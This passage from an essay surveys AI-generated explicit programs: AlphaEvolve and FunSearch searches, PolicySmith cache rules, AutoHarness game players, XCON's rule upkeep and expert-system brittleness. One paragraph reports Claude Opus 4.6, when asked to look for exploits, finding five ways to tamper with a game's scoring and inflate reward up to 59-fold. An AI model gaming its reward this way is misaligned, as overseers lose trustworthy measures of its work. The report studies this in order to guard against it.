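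Designers can also combine the approaches. *RoboDuo* (2026) added code to an unchanged π0.5 model to check the model's work and retry failed steps, which raised the average success rate from 32% to between 39% and 43%.

### What a person can read in each design

HuGo's program is the most readable part of any of these systems. A reviewer can see when the robot will stop walking, which hand it will use and how far it will reach, and can change any of these before the robot moves. The program doesn't show how the robot keeps its balance or grips the box, because the low-level network controls that. Programs built from ready-made functions have the same limit. *Coding Agents with Harness for Safe Robot Control* (2026) points out that a function in such a program may move the arm in a straight line even if something is in the way, so the code that calls it can look safe when the movement isn't.

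Gao and colleagues' agent leaves a record of every piece of code it ran, which helps an investigator after an accident. But nobody can approve a finished program beforehand, because the language model decides what to write next as it goes. The agent also relies on a neural network to outline objects in the camera image. *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that perception and the physical world are not code, even when code uses measurements of them.

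With Eureka, the reward function is readable but the policy isn't. Ma and colleagues' notation makes the gap clear. If R is the reward function, the trained policy is:

π = A(R, M)

Here M is the simulated world and A is the learning algorithm. A person who reads the reward function R knows what was scored during training, but the policy also depends on M and A. Ma and colleagues note that the same reward can give very different results when only the learning algorithm's settings change.

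The reward function R also scores behavior without specifying which movements to use. Two policies can get the same total in different ways, such as turning an object slowly with three fingers or flicking it with one. R had no influence on what the network learned for situations that never came up in training, and the finished robot doesn't normally use R.

The policy itself is a long list of weights. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes such a list as an unstructured and non-unique representation of behavior, since different weights can produce the same actions. Someone who wants to know what a Eureka-trained hand will do with a slippery object has to test it, but reading the reward function can help them choose the tests. The faulty penalty in the printed example, for instance, is a good reason to check whether the hand spins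 things too fast.

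## Automated search for specialized algorithms

Eureka found its reward functions by writing many of them, testing each one and building on the best. The same approach can search for the finished program itself. A coding agent that studies replays usually revises one controller at a time, while this kind of search keeps a large pool of programs and may test thousands. Researchers call it evolutionary program search because it repeatedly varies programs and selects among them.

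### How the search works

The method comes from FunSearch, which Bernardino Romera-Paredes and colleagues published in *Nature* in January 2024. Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, later extended it into a system called AlphaEvolve. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a loop that works roughly like this:

1. A person writes a scoring function, which runs a program and returns one or more numbers. The person also supplies a simple starting program and marks the parts that may change.
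2. The system picks one program from the pool to improve, and a few other good ones as examples.
3. It puts these programs and their scores into a prompt, with any useful background such as equations or research papers.
4. A language model replies with an edit, which consists of a piece of the old code and its replacement.
5. The system applies the edit and runs the scoring function on the new program.
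6. It adds the new program and its scores to the pool, then returns to step 2.

The pool holds varied programs as well as the best one, because a low-scoring program may contain an idea that helps later. When Novikov and colleagues removed the pool and gave the model the same starting program every time, results got worse on both problems used in this test.

FunSearch and AlphaEvolve differ mainly in scale:

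| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Code it can change | One Python function of up to 10–20 lines | Whole files in any language, up to hundreds of lines |
| Model outputs per search | Millions | Thousands |
| Time to test one program | Up to 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, on many chips at once |
| Gains from a stronger language model | No | Yes |

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply two 4×4 grids of numbers using 48 multiplications. The usual way takes 64, and a method that Volker Strassen published in 1969 takes 49. AlphaEvolve wrote a search program that found the new method, which also works for complex numbers. Larger grids can use the method repeatedly on smaller blocks, so the reduction grows with grid size. Multiplying two 1,024×1,024 grids takes 48⁵ multiplications instead of 49⁵, or about 10% fewer.

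Novikov and colleagues also tested AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known answer on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%, though many of the improvements were tiny. For example, it arranged 593 spheres around a central one in 11 dimensions, one more than the previous record.

### A scheduling formula for Google's data centers

Job scheduling in Google's data centers provides a better example of a specialized system in daily use. A program called Borg assigns each job to a machine. If a machine runs out of memory, no new job can use its free processors, which engineers call stranded. AlphaEvolve searched for a formula that ranks the available machines so that less capacity is stranded.

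It found one that fits in seven lines of code:

score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

Here c is the share of the machine's free processors that the job would use, and m is the share of its free memory. Borg prefers the machine with the highest score. The last two terms add up to 2 when c and m are equal, and their sum grows as c and m move apart, so the formula favors machines where the job would use similar shares of both resources. The first two terms favor machines with plenty of room.

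Suppose a job needs 4 processors and 16 GB of memory:

| Machine | Free processors | Free memory | c | m | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 32 GB | 0.5 | 0.5 | −3.0 |
| B | 5 | 64 GB | 0.8 | 0.25 | −4.6 |
| C | 16 | 64 GB | 0.25 | 0.25 | −2.5 |

Machine B comes last because the job would leave it with 48 GB of free memory but only one free processor. Even this short program could mislead a reader, because the code calls c and m "residuals", which suggests what is left over, although they measure what the job uses.

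AlphaEvolve scored candidate formulas in a simulator that replayed past workloads. The team then tested the best formula on recent data that the search had not used, and deployed it across all of Google's data centers. Measurements after deployment agreed with the simulator. On average, the formula recovers 0.7% of Google's computing resources, which would otherwise be stranded. It had been in use for over a year when Google DeepMind announced the system in *AlphaEvolve* (2025).

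The team had considered deep reinforcement learning for the same job. Novikov and colleagues say they preferred the code because it performed better and because engineers could interpret it, debug it, predict its behavior and deploy it easily. They don't report the learned policy's score, so outsiders can't judge how much performance influenced the decision.

The deployment advantage is also smaller than it sounds, since Google has put a learned model into Borg as well. Google Research's *Solving virtual machine puzzles* explains that models usually run on separate servers, but Borg would have to schedule those servers, so a failure in one could bring down the other. The engineers avoided this by compiling the model into the Borg program.

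Borg's design also made the formula safe to try. Borg first finds the machines that can run the job, and the formula only ranks them, so a bad formula could waste capacity but couldn't send a job to a machine without enough memory.

### Later results

AlphaEvolve also found better rules for splitting up the large matrix multiplications used to train Gemini, Google's language model. The new rules made that operation 23% faster and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. The search took days, while engineers would have needed months. In this case, cheap engineering produced an explicit program that made a learned system cheaper to train.

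Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) lists results from the following year. Some of them are better explicit programs:

- New rules for reorganizing stored data in Spanner, a Google database, reduced the ratio of data written to storage to data in the original request by 20%.
- The search took two days to find better rules for what a cache should discard, work that had previously taken people months.
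- FM Logistic, a logistics company, improved its delivery routes by 10.4% and saved over 15,000 kilometers a year. If the percentage refers to distance, the routes totaled only about 150,000 kilometers.

But many of the results are better neural networks. AlphaEvolve improved a Google model that corrects DNA sequencing errors, which cut errors in detecting genetic variants by 30%. A network that plans the flow of electricity through a grid went from finding a workable plan 14% of the time to over 88%. The payments company Klarna doubled the training speed of one of its largest models, and Google Cloud reported in July 2026 that this took three weeks and nearly 6,000 candidate programs.

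All of these figures come from Google or its customers, and the list includes no failures, so it is poor evidence of how often a search produces a useful result. The list does show that the same tool helps both kinds of system.

Other groups have built similar tools. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports that its open-source version matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks, so a company probably doesn't need Google's system to try this approach.

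### Why the search needs a cheap and reliable score

A search like this runs the scoring function on every candidate, so the computing time adds up quickly. Scoring one million FunSearch candidates at 20 minutes each would take a single processor 38 years. AlphaEvolve needs far fewer candidates, and Novikov and colleagues consider it feasible to spend around 100 hours of computing on each. At that rate, a thousand candidates would still take 100,000 hours.

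Those hours can be spread across many machines, but a specialist's time doesn't scale that way, so a search can't rely on expert review of each candidate. Novikov and colleagues say AlphaEvolve's main limitation is that it needs an automatic evaluator. They exclude tasks that require manual experiments and note that researchers can simulate or automate only some experiments in the natural sciences.

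The score also has to be reliable, because the search keeps whatever scores well. Scores in mathematics are unusually reliable. When AlphaEvolve proposed a way to multiply matrices, the scoring function rounded its numbers to whole or half values and checked that the method was exactly right. A data-center simulator is less reliable, so the test on new data and the measurements after deployment mattered.

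Writing the scoring function can also take a lot of expert time. Google DeepMind says it set up most of the mathematical experiments in hours. But *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people use AlphaEvolve, found that specialists spent many months discovering the hidden constraints and scoring rules that led it to valid solutions. These accounts are compatible if the specialists' goals were harder to define. A mathematician can state exactly what counts as a better arrangement of spheres, but other users may not learn what they forgot to specify until the search returns something useless. In the cost comparison, this work belongs in V.

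A single number can also be too little information to show what is wrong with a program. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Gallego (2026) had language models write programs for a simulated community of ten agents who collect apples. The apples grow only if some agents clean a river, and agents lose points when they clean. Too little or too much cleaning can produce the same average reward, so the reward alone can't be used to determine whether the program should make agents clean more or less.

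Gallego therefore gave the models extra measures, including how equally the agents shared the rewards and how long the apples lasted. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the average score rose from 1.79 to 2.75. Each version had only three runs and their ranges overlapped, so the size of the gain is uncertain. A simple reinforcement learning method scored −0.16, but it was a weak baseline, and the programs the models wrote had access to the whole game state and to ready-made route-finding functions.

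Gallego also checked whether a program could cheat. When he told Claude Opus 4.6 to look for exploits, it found five ways to tamper with the game instead of playing it. Some raised the reward as much as 59-fold, and the measures of equality and sustainability improved too, so those measures would not have exposed the cheating. He saw no sign of cheating in the ordinary runs. Still, anyone running a long search would be wise to keep the scoring code where candidate programs can't change it.

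### Writing a new policy for each deployment

Operating systems and networks depend on many small decision rules, such as which files to keep in fast storage and how quickly to send data. Experts write these rules by hand and tune them for typical conditions, but the best rule varies with the workload and the hardware. In the HotNets workshop paper *Man-Made Heuristics Are Dead. Long Live Code Generators!*, Dwivedula, Saxena and colleagues (2025) propose searching for a new rule for each deployment and present a prototype called PolicySmith.

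The first test was a cache, a small, fast store that must discard something when it is full. Each search used a recording of one computer's real storage requests. GPT-4o mini, a small model, wrote 25 rules for choosing what to discard in each of 20 rounds, and was given the two best rules so far each time. A rule's score was the share of requests that the cache could not serve.

Part of the best rule from the first search looks like this, with clearer names:

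```
score = 20 * times_used
score -= time_since_last_use / 300
score -= size / 500
if used_more_often_than_70_percent_of_objects:
    score += 50
else:
    score -= 5
```

The cache discards the object with the lowest score. Dwivedula and colleagues ran eight searches, and each of the eight rules matched or beat all 14 existing algorithms on the recording it had been optimized for, which makes the result partly circular. The other recordings are a fairer test. The first rule beat every existing algorithm on 48% of the 105 recordings in its collection, and the other three rules from that collection did so on 14% to 42%.

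On average across each collection, however, a 1998 algorithm called GDSF still beat all the new rules. This supports the argument for specialization, though the gain is small. When the best algorithm was chosen for each recording, including the new rules among the options improved results by about 2%. The eight searches cost about $7 in model fees, and the first needed 5.5 hours of processor time. At that price, even a small gain could be worthwhile for a large company if it can tell which rule to use.

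One line of the published rule also looks like a mistake. It is supposed to penalize objects that nobody has used for a long time, but it seems to compare the clock time of an object's last use with a duration. The rule still scored highest in its search because the score measures only the performance of the whole program, so a line that makes no sense can go undetected.

The second test was congestion control in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Congestion control determines how much data a computer sends before it waits for confirmation. A bug in the kernel can crash the whole machine, so Linux has a verifier that rejects unsafe programs before they run. Of 100 candidates, 63 passed on the first try, and another 19 passed after the model received the error messages.

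On a simulated network link, the programs that passed used between 23% and 98% of the available capacity and added delays of 2 to 40 milliseconds. Dwivedula and colleagues did not compare them with existing algorithms, so the test shows that generated code can run in the kernel but not whether it performs well. They also leave several problems open, including how to detect when conditions have changed enough to need a new rule and how separately generated rules affect each other.

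### AutoHarness

Language models often break the rules of games even when they have learned them. In a recent chess competition, 78% of the losses by Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small Google model, came from illegal moves. In *AutoHarness*, Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues (2026) had the same model write code to prevent this. The code checks each move the model suggests and prompts the model for another if the move is illegal. In testing, the finished code allowed only legal moves in all 145 text-based games they tried.

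They then removed the language model from play and had it write a complete player in Python for 16 one-player games. The search kept earlier versions in a tree and used Thompson sampling to choose which to revise. This method draws a random estimate of each version's quality, based on its results so far, and picks the highest. Versions with uncertain prospects therefore still get a chance. Each version's value was:

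H = 0 if the program makes an illegal move, otherwise 0.5 + 0.5r

where r is the game's reward, from 0 to 1. The search took 89 revisions per game on average. The finished programs ran without a language model and had these average rewards:

| Player | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Python programs written by Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.870 |
| GPT-5.2 with high reasoning effort (GPT-5.2-High) | 0.844 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.707 |
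| GPT-5.2 without reasoning | 0.635 |

The programs look stronger on average than they do game by game. They beat GPT-5.2-High in three games, tied in eight and lost in five, so their wins must have been by larger margins than their losses. GPT-5.2-High played each game only five times, while the programs played each 20 times, and a gap of 0.026 could easily be due to chance. GPT-5.2 is also older than the models in the robot studies, and newer models might well close the gap.

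The programs probably did not overfit much. Their average value at the end of the search was 0.939, which corresponds to a reward of about 0.878, and they scored 0.870 in the final test.

The difference in running cost is much clearer. The two versions of GPT-5.2 cost about $640 for 240 plays, or roughly $2.70 per play, while the Python programs cost almost nothing to run. These figures leave out the model calls made during the search, but a company would pay for those only once.

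Lou and colleagues did not try complete programs for two-player games, where good play depends on what the opponent does. Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *PolicyEvolve*, score such programs by matching them against a pool of earlier ones. A new program joins the pool once it wins more than 60% of its matches, and the pool ranks its members with the Elo system from chess. If two players have ratings R_A and R_B, the expected score of player A is:

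E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A 60% expected score corresponds to a rating lead of about 70 points. Lv and colleagues report that their programs beat programs produced by other prompting methods. But ratings within the pool are less reliable than a fixed test, because a program can beat every other program in the pool and still lose to a strategy that none of them use.

### Code world models

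A program can also handle an opponent by looking ahead during the game, which requires a simulator. Weng's Ant controller planned in a copy of the task's simulator. If no copy is available, a language model can try to write one. Kevin Murphy, a Google DeepMind researcher who worked on AutoHarness, calls a simulator written this way a code world model in *Code Synthesis for Improving Agentic Decision Making* (Murphy, 2026).

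A world model predicts what happens next. In its simplest form it is a function F:

sₜ₊₁ = F(sₜ, aₜ)

where sₜ is the current state of the game, aₜ is the move, and sₜ₊₁ is the state that follows. For tic-tac-toe, F takes a board and a move and returns the board with the new X or O on it.

The language model writes a first version of F from the written rules and recordings of past games. Each recorded move becomes a test, because the recording contains the correct next state. The score is the number of tests that F passes. The model reads the failures and revises the code, and a tree search like the one in AutoHarness chooses which version to revise next. The search therefore has an automatic score even when nobody knows how to play the game well.

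The planner then uses the finished code to choose moves by Monte Carlo tree search. It simulates many continuations from the current position, assuming the opponent chooses moves the same way. It spends more simulations on moves that have gone well so far, then plays the one that looks best. The language model can also write a function that estimates how good a position is, so the planner doesn't have to simulate every game to the end. Recordings don't contain correct values for this function, so Murphy's team has several versions compete and keeps the winner.

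Card games are much harder because players can't see all the cards, so the model has to write extra code to infer the hidden ones. Murphy reports that getting the code right takes hundreds of attempts when the recordings also hide those cards, and he describes gin rummy as "just too hard" even when the recordings show every card.

A wrong simulator can also pass tests based on recordings. Murphy gives the example of a game with a four-sided die. A simulator with a six-sided die can reproduce every recorded roll, because 1 to 4 are all possible, but a planner using it will prepare for fives and sixes that never come up. Scoring simulators by the probability they assign to the recordings can catch this error. The six-sided version gives each roll a probability of 1/6 instead of 1/4, so ten recorded rolls are about 58 times less likely under it than under the correct version.

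Murphy also found it hard to write reliable simulators for the text games in AutoHarness. The move checker avoids most of this difficulty because it predicts only whether a move is legal and leaves the choice among legal moves to the language model.

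## Keeping a growing rule system working

AlphaEvolve's search for a scheduling formula ended once it had found a good one. A company that runs on a large set of rules has to keep changing them, because its products change and users find cases that the rules get wrong. In the cost comparison, this work is m, the yearly hours of maintenance, and Weng's argument depends more on m than on the cost of the first version. A well-documented example of such upkeep from the 1980s is XCON, the expert system that Digital Equipment Corporation used to configure its computer orders.

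### XCON's growth from 250 to 6,200 rules

Digital let customers choose from hundreds of components, so most of the computers it sold were one of a kind. Staff had to check each order for missing or incompatible parts and work out where everything went in the cabinets. Several attempts to automate the job with ordinary programs had failed.

In *The Formative Years* (1981), John McDermott describes how he built a rule-based program at Carnegie Mellon University to configure computer orders for Digital. He learned the task from a Digital engineer and two manuals, and in about three months he wrote 250 rules that could configure simple orders. Complex orders required another 500 rules. He was surprised that the special cases needed twice as much knowledge as the basic task. Six experts then examined the program's output for 50 real orders and found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix. Digital began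 using the program in January 1980, after less than one person-year of work.

Upkeep was harder. Stephen Polit, who worked at Digital, writes in *R1 And Beyond* (1984) that the group maintaining XCON consisted mostly of engineers who were not AI experts, and that none of them knew the language its rules were written in. They needed about a year and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon before they could maintain it alone. When a companion program for sales staff arrived, they had no time for it, and Digital had to train more people. The company eventually set up a 14-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship. Polit thought that maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system.

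| Date | Rules in XCON |
|---|---|
| April 1979 | about 250 |
| September 1979 | about 750 |
| About 1981 | about 1,000 |
| 1984 | 2,500 |
| 1987 | 6,200 |

By 1987 about half of XCON's rules changed every year, according to *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987). That is roughly 3,100 a year, or 12 every working day. XCON still configured orders satisfactorily, but it was getting steadily harder to change, and Digital was writing a successor in RIME, a new rule language it had designed for easier maintenance.

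### Why each new rule is harder to add

McDermott wrote the rules in a language called OPS. Its interpreter compares every rule with the current state of the order and applies one that fits. If several fit, it prefers the one that matches more details, on the assumption that this rule covers a special case. Two simplified rules might be:

```
Rule 1: if a module is waiting and a slot is free,
        put the module in the slot.

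Rule 2: if a module is waiting and a slot is free
        and the module is a terminal interface,
        check for panel space first.
```

Rule 2 replaces Rule 1 for terminal interfaces, although neither rule refers to the other. Suppose an engineer later edits Rule 1 so that it always leaves one slot empty. If terminal interfaces reach their slots through other rules, the edit won't affect them, and the engineer couldn't learn this from reading Rule 1.

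A system with n rules has n(n − 1)/2 pairs that could interact in this way. That is about 31,000 pairs for 250 rules and about 19 million for 6,200. Most pairs never interact, because McDermott grouped the rules by subtask. If XCON's 6,200 rules had fallen into 100 equal groups that never affected each other, only about 189,000 pairs could have interacted.

In *Learning Beyond Gradients*, Weng calls the general problem coupling complexity, meaning the number of interdependent states, rules, tests, feedback signals and past constraints that one update has to take into account. Program length is a poor measure of it. In his example, a 500-line program with separate parts and good tests may be easier to maintain than an 80-line program in which every line affects every other.

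Weng thinks an agent can handle more coupling when the model is stronger, has a longer context (the text it can take in at once), keeps better notes and has better tools. Separate modules, tests and clear feedback also help. Modules limit how far an edit reaches, and a test can show that an edit broke something without the agent having to work through the whole program. Weng offers these as working hypotheses and proposes no way to measure coupling complexity, so they are hard to test directly.

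He also describes how a system decays when rules are added but never removed. A programmer adds a rule to fix case A, which breaks case B, so the programmer adds another. After enough of these patches, nobody dares to delete a rule because nobody knows which cases still depend on it, and programmers have to work around rules that may no longer serve any purpose. Weng recommends compressing the system regularly by merging many patches into a simpler rule. For instance, twenty rules for twenty cabinet models might become one rule and a table of cabinet sizes. An agent with records of old cases can rerun them to check that the merged rule gives the same answers.

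It is uncertain whether agents will do this. A coding agent wrote many task-specific robot tools for Gao and colleagues, and most of them failed when rerun. An essay by htmx, which makes a tool for building web pages, warns that language models produce large amounts of code without being held back by complexity. It predicts the same result its author has seen with prolific human programmers, where any change creates as many bugs as it fixes. The essay acknowledges that it asserts the growth of complexity "without proof". Its remedy is an engineer who removes code and refuses additions, which is similar to Weng's compression.

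At XCON's pace of 3,100 changes a year, even a low error rate adds up. If 1% of those changes broke something without anyone noticing, the system would gain 31 hidden faults a year.

### Twelve student programming contests

Yang and colleagues used a benchmark called AAArena to test how far agents can improve a program as it grows. The benchmark has 12 games from a yearly contest at Tsinghua University, in which students read the rules of a new game and write programs to play it. The archive holds 1,920 of those programs, each with a fixed rating. Some students have more than one version in it.

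Each agent received the rules, a software kit, the leaderboard and the source code of the program ranked 40th. It could then spend two budgets however it liked:

- 128 small matches against opponents of its choice, which returned detailed replays
- 16 full evaluations against every program in the archive, which returned its rating, its rank and the result against each opponent

The final result was the best fully evaluated version, so a later bad edit couldn't lower it. Yang and colleagues tested seven models, ran each three times per game and reported the median. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 ran in Claude Code and the other six in Codex. "Rule size" in the table is the number of separate elements, such as names, numbers and comparisons, in a formal description of the game's rules.

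| Game | Rule size | Student programs | Best rank of any agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pacman | 1,127 | 44 | 1 |
| SnakeGo | 1,538 | 141 | 1 |
| Rollman | 1,539 | 64 | 1 |
| MoneCraft | 1,823 | 112 | 1 |
| AntWar | 2,160 | 114 | 5 |
| LostSpace | 2,297 | 111 | 1 |
| AquaWar | 2,531 | 170 | 1 |
| Generals | 2,683 | 197 | 10 |
| Dorado | 4,241 | 323 | 2 |
| Miracle | 4,391 | 253 | 6 |
| LOTA | 4,513 | 200 | 15 |
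| AntWar2 | 6,368 | 191 | 5 |

Agents finished first in six games. Opus 5.5 did so in all six, GPT6-sol and GLM-5.3 in four each, Qwen 3.8 in three, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro in two each, and LongCat 2.0 in one. Agents finished first in five of the six games with the smallest rule descriptions but only one of the six with the largest.

This fits the idea of a limit on coupling, since a game with more rules gives a program more to keep consistent. But rule size does not measure how hard a game is to play well. For example, Go scores 501 by the same count and chess scores 1,551. The number of competitors could also explain the result. The six games where agents came first had an average of 107 student programs, while the other six had 213, which by itself made first place harder to reach in the second group.

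First place also means only that a program has the highest rating, which it can earn without beating the previous leader. The agents got feedback from the same archive that decided their rank, so they could have tuned their programs to those opponents. Yang and colleagues note that the results do not measure play against new opponents.

Most of the code the agents wrote was the kind that accumulates special cases. Across the 84 best programs, one per model and game, if-then rules and hand-weighted scoring formulas made up 79% of the decision-making code on average. Code that simulates future moves exceeded 10% in only seven programs. Within each game, programs with a smaller share of if-then rules tended to have higher ratings, but the correlation was weak, averaging 0.35.

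### GLM-5.3's Dorado run

In the game Dorado, two players mine gold, recruit and upgrade heroes, and try to destroy each other's base. GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, which sponsored the study, improved its program from rank 41 to rank 2.

The agent's first edits, on when to attack and how to defend the base, brought its program only to rank 35. The larger gains came from understanding how the mines worked. A mine produces at the rate of its best miner, so a second hero adds nothing. The program had been counting dead heroes as miners and sending several living ones to the same mine. The agent fixed the count and raised the penalty for each hero already at a mine from 600 to 2,000 points, which brought the program to rank 29. Raising the penalty again to 5,000 brought it to rank 18.

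| Full evaluation | Edit | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Ignore dead miners, spread heroes across mines | 29 |
| 9 | Penalize sharing a mine more heavily | 18 |
| 10 | Track when each mine opens and closes | 14 |
| 11 | Spend upgrades on two core heroes, keep mining | 3 |
| 16 | Counterattack with one hero, only after sustained attacks | 2 |

Other edits made the program much worse. A version with four heroes fell to rank 46, and one that used the Sacrifice ability unconditionally fell to rank 43, both below where the run had started. Yang and colleagues don't explain these drops. A fourth hero may have taken gold that the upgrades needed. If so, a reasonable change undermined a rule elsewhere in the program. The agent restored its best version before trying anything else.

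Restoring a saved version limits the damage from a bad edit, but the agent still has to come up with good edits. *From Agent Failures to Text Policies* (Ray and Goyal, 2026) examines why this is difficult. Ray and Goyal gave two small language models short written rules for text-based games. Rules written by people raised the success rate from 15.6% to 20.6%. Rules the models derived from step-by-step records of their own attempts scored 1.9 percentage points below the original instructions.

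Ray and Goyal read 32 of the machine-written rules and judged seven to be sound strategies. Nine were too general to be useful, and 16 were shortcuts, wrong or malformed. Often a model identified what went wrong in one game but not when the lesson applied elsewhere. They point out that a new rule can help in the situations that prompted it and hurt in others, so it isn't safe to choose rules by their average performance. Both models have only about 7 billion weights and are far weaker than the agents in AAArena, so the failure rate is weak evidence about current agents.

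### More matches, different opponents and other players' replays

GLM-5.3 continued on four of the games where it had not finished first, with three times the original budget. It improved in two but still did not finish first in any. The table compares these results with those of Opus 5.5 on the normal budget.

| Game | GLM-5.3, normal budget | GLM-5.3, triple budget | Opus 5.5, normal budget |
|---|---|---|---|
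| AntWar2 | 9 | 6 | 5 |
| Generals | 17 | 17 | 10 |
| LOTA | 22 | 22 | 15 |
| Miracle | 26 | 19 | 6 |

Opus 5.5 did better with the normal amount of feedback than GLM-5.3 did with three times as much. A larger token budget does not explain the difference, since Opus 5.5 used 737 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) across the 12 games, against 901 million for GLM-5.3. The result supports Weng's hypothesis that a stronger model can maintain a more complicated program, although part of the difference may come from the software each model ran in. It also suggests that a company whose agent has stopped improving might do better to wait for a stronger model than to pay for more testing.

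More detailed feedback helped in all three games where Yang and colleagues varied it. With full replays, GLM-5.3 ranked 1st in Pacman, 9th in AntWar and 15th in Miracle. When it learned only whether it had won each small match, it ranked 11th, 22nd and 23rd.

The choice of opponents also mattered. Practicing only against the top four programs gave the worst results in all three games, perhaps because losing every match badly gives little information about which part to fix. A fixed ladder of opponents, starting at rank 30 and moving up, worked best in Pacman and AntWar, while letting the agent choose its opponents worked best in Miracle.

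The researchers then had GLM-5.3 study replays of matches between other players' programs instead of its own matches, while still receiving full evaluations of its program. It again reached rank 1 in Pacman but did worse in AntWar, at rank 19 instead of 5. In Miracle it reached rank 15 instead of 26, which Yang and colleagues take as a sign that other players' experience can get an agent past a plateau. But in the test of replay detail, a run that learned from its own Miracle matches under the same budget also reached rank 15, so the improvement could be ordinary variation between runs.

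### Upkeep over months and years

AAArena tests a narrower task than the one Digital's staff had. Each agent worked in one continuous session, and neither the opponents nor the rules of the game changed. XCON's maintainers had to keep up with new Digital products, which can make old tests wrong. If Digital redesigned a cabinet, the saved answer for an old order would no longer be right, and an agent that treated it as correct would undo a necessary edit. Tests based on Breakout's maximum score don't have this problem because that score is fixed.

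Ordinary software offers some evidence over longer periods. The Rust version of Bun and Anthropic's own code are large codebases in daily use, so agents can contribute to upkeep at that scale. But engineers directed and reviewed the work, and neither case shows whether machine-written code gets harder to change as it grows, as XCON did.

Cheap labor would still have removed much of Digital's trouble. A coding agent can learn an unfamiliar rule language from its manual, so it would not need a year of help from the university or a nine-month apprenticeship. Suppose each of XCON's 3,100 yearly changes took four hours of engineering and a 15-minute check by a product expert, and both people were paid $100 an hour. Upkeep would cost about $1.3 million a year. With AI engineering at the Bun port's rate of $27.50 an hour, it would cost about $420,000, and the experts' share of the cost would rise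 from 6% to 19%.

Fifteen minutes may be too little. In the 1979 test, the experts spent about an hour on each order even after they were used to the task. An agent could rerun thousands of old orders overnight and flag every answer that changed, but someone who knows the products would have to decide which changes were right. Digital also had no single source in 1979 for the eight to ten facts that XCON needed about each of 420 components, and collecting them took three months of labor.

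Weng's claim about maintenance is therefore convincing for programs like his Breakout player, where a failure can be replayed and the score stays valid. For a system of XCON's size, with half the rules changing every year, agents would plausibly make upkeep much cheaper, but it is uncertain whether they could stop the rules from becoming harder to change.

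## Failure in situations the builders did not foresee

Every explicit system has a design envelope, the range of situations its builders foresaw and tested. Brittleness means failing sharply, often without warning, outside that range. Maintainers can fix a wrong rule only after somebody notices a wrong answer, and the program often gives no sign that its answer is wrong. Brittleness was one of the main complaints against expert systems in the 1980s, and it is less clearly a labor problem than maintenance is.

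### McCarthy's cholera patient

In *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (1984), John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, called expert systems "brittle" because they were hard to extend beyond the scope their designers had in mind and usually did not detect when they had reached their limits.

His example was MYCIN. If a user entered that a patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines, MYCIN recommended two weeks of tetracycline, an antibiotic, and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die of cholera long before that. A doctor would know to treat the diarrhea too.

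McCarthy found that MYCIN had entries for bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection, antibiotics and treatments, but none for illness or death. Adding a rule about keeping the patient alive while the drug works would probably have required new kinds of entry, and therefore redesigning part of the program.

MYCIN handled a newly discovered bacterium better than it handled the cholera case. Doctors came to understand Legionnaires' disease only after the program was finished, and if a user typed in the name of a new bacterium, MYCIN displayed "unrecognized response". The message was unhelpful, but a doctor who saw it would know to look elsewhere. The cholera case produced no such warning because every word in it was already in MYCIN's vocabulary.

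### Lenat's broad knowledge

Lenat sought to give programs the general knowledge they lacked. In *CYC*, Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) quoted McCarthy's diagnosis and pointed out that when people's expert knowledge fails, they fall back on general knowledge, which is weaker but covers more, and draw analogies from distant fields. A doctor who is out of ideas, for example, might think of the disease as an enemy army and try to contain it.

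In *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, Lenat and Feigenbaum (1987) compared an expert system's competence to a high plateau with a cliff at its edge. People's competence also has limits, but it is much broader and declines more gradually. An engineer with an unfamiliar faulty circuit can use general electronics, try turning the device off and on, or remember what was wrong with the car last month. A program for diagnosing skin diseases can't fall back on general knowledge or analogy, and might conclude that a ten-year-old car with reddish spots has measles.

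Lenat and Feigenbaum estimated that many useful tasks need only 50 to 1,000 rules to match a typical practitioner, and that doubling the number of rules would bring a program most of the way to full expertise. Each rule after that covers a rarer case and is worth less. Cheap labor should help, because a rule that applies once a year may be worth writing if it costs a few cents.

Language models now have much of the general knowledge that Lenat wanted to write down for Cyc. A coding agent that wrote a new MYCIN would very likely include fluids for cholera patients. But the finished program would contain only the knowledge that the agent put into it, so it could still fail in situations that knowledge didn't cover.

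### Why tests miss the failures

A program that plans a car's path might use ten yes-or-no conditions, such as whether it is raining, whether it is dark and whether a pedestrian is near the road. These give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, so 100 tests, each of a different combination, would cover fewer than 10% of them.

Many faults still show up, because most depend on only a few of the conditions. If a fault appears whenever k particular conditions hold together, and each condition is true in half the tests, the chance that 100 random tests all miss it is (1 − 1/2ᵏ)¹⁰⁰:

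| Conditions that must coincide | How often they do | Chance that 100 tests miss the fault |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 4 | almost zero |
| 5 | 1 in 32 | 4% |
| 7 | 1 in 128 | 46% |
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 91% |

The dangerous conditions are often rare. If two of them are independent and each holds 1% of the time, they coincide in one case in 10,000. A set of 100 tests taken from ordinary use then has a 99% chance of missing the combination, but a system that handles 10,000 cases a day will encounter it about once a day.

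An eleventh condition doubles the number of combinations to 2,048, while the builders may add only a rule or two for it. The new rules can also change when the old ones apply, as in XCON. A coding agent could easily generate and run all the combinations, but somebody has to decide the right answer for each. At one minute per combination and $100 an hour, an expert would need about 17 hours and $1,700 for ten conditions. Twenty conditions would cost about $1.7 million.

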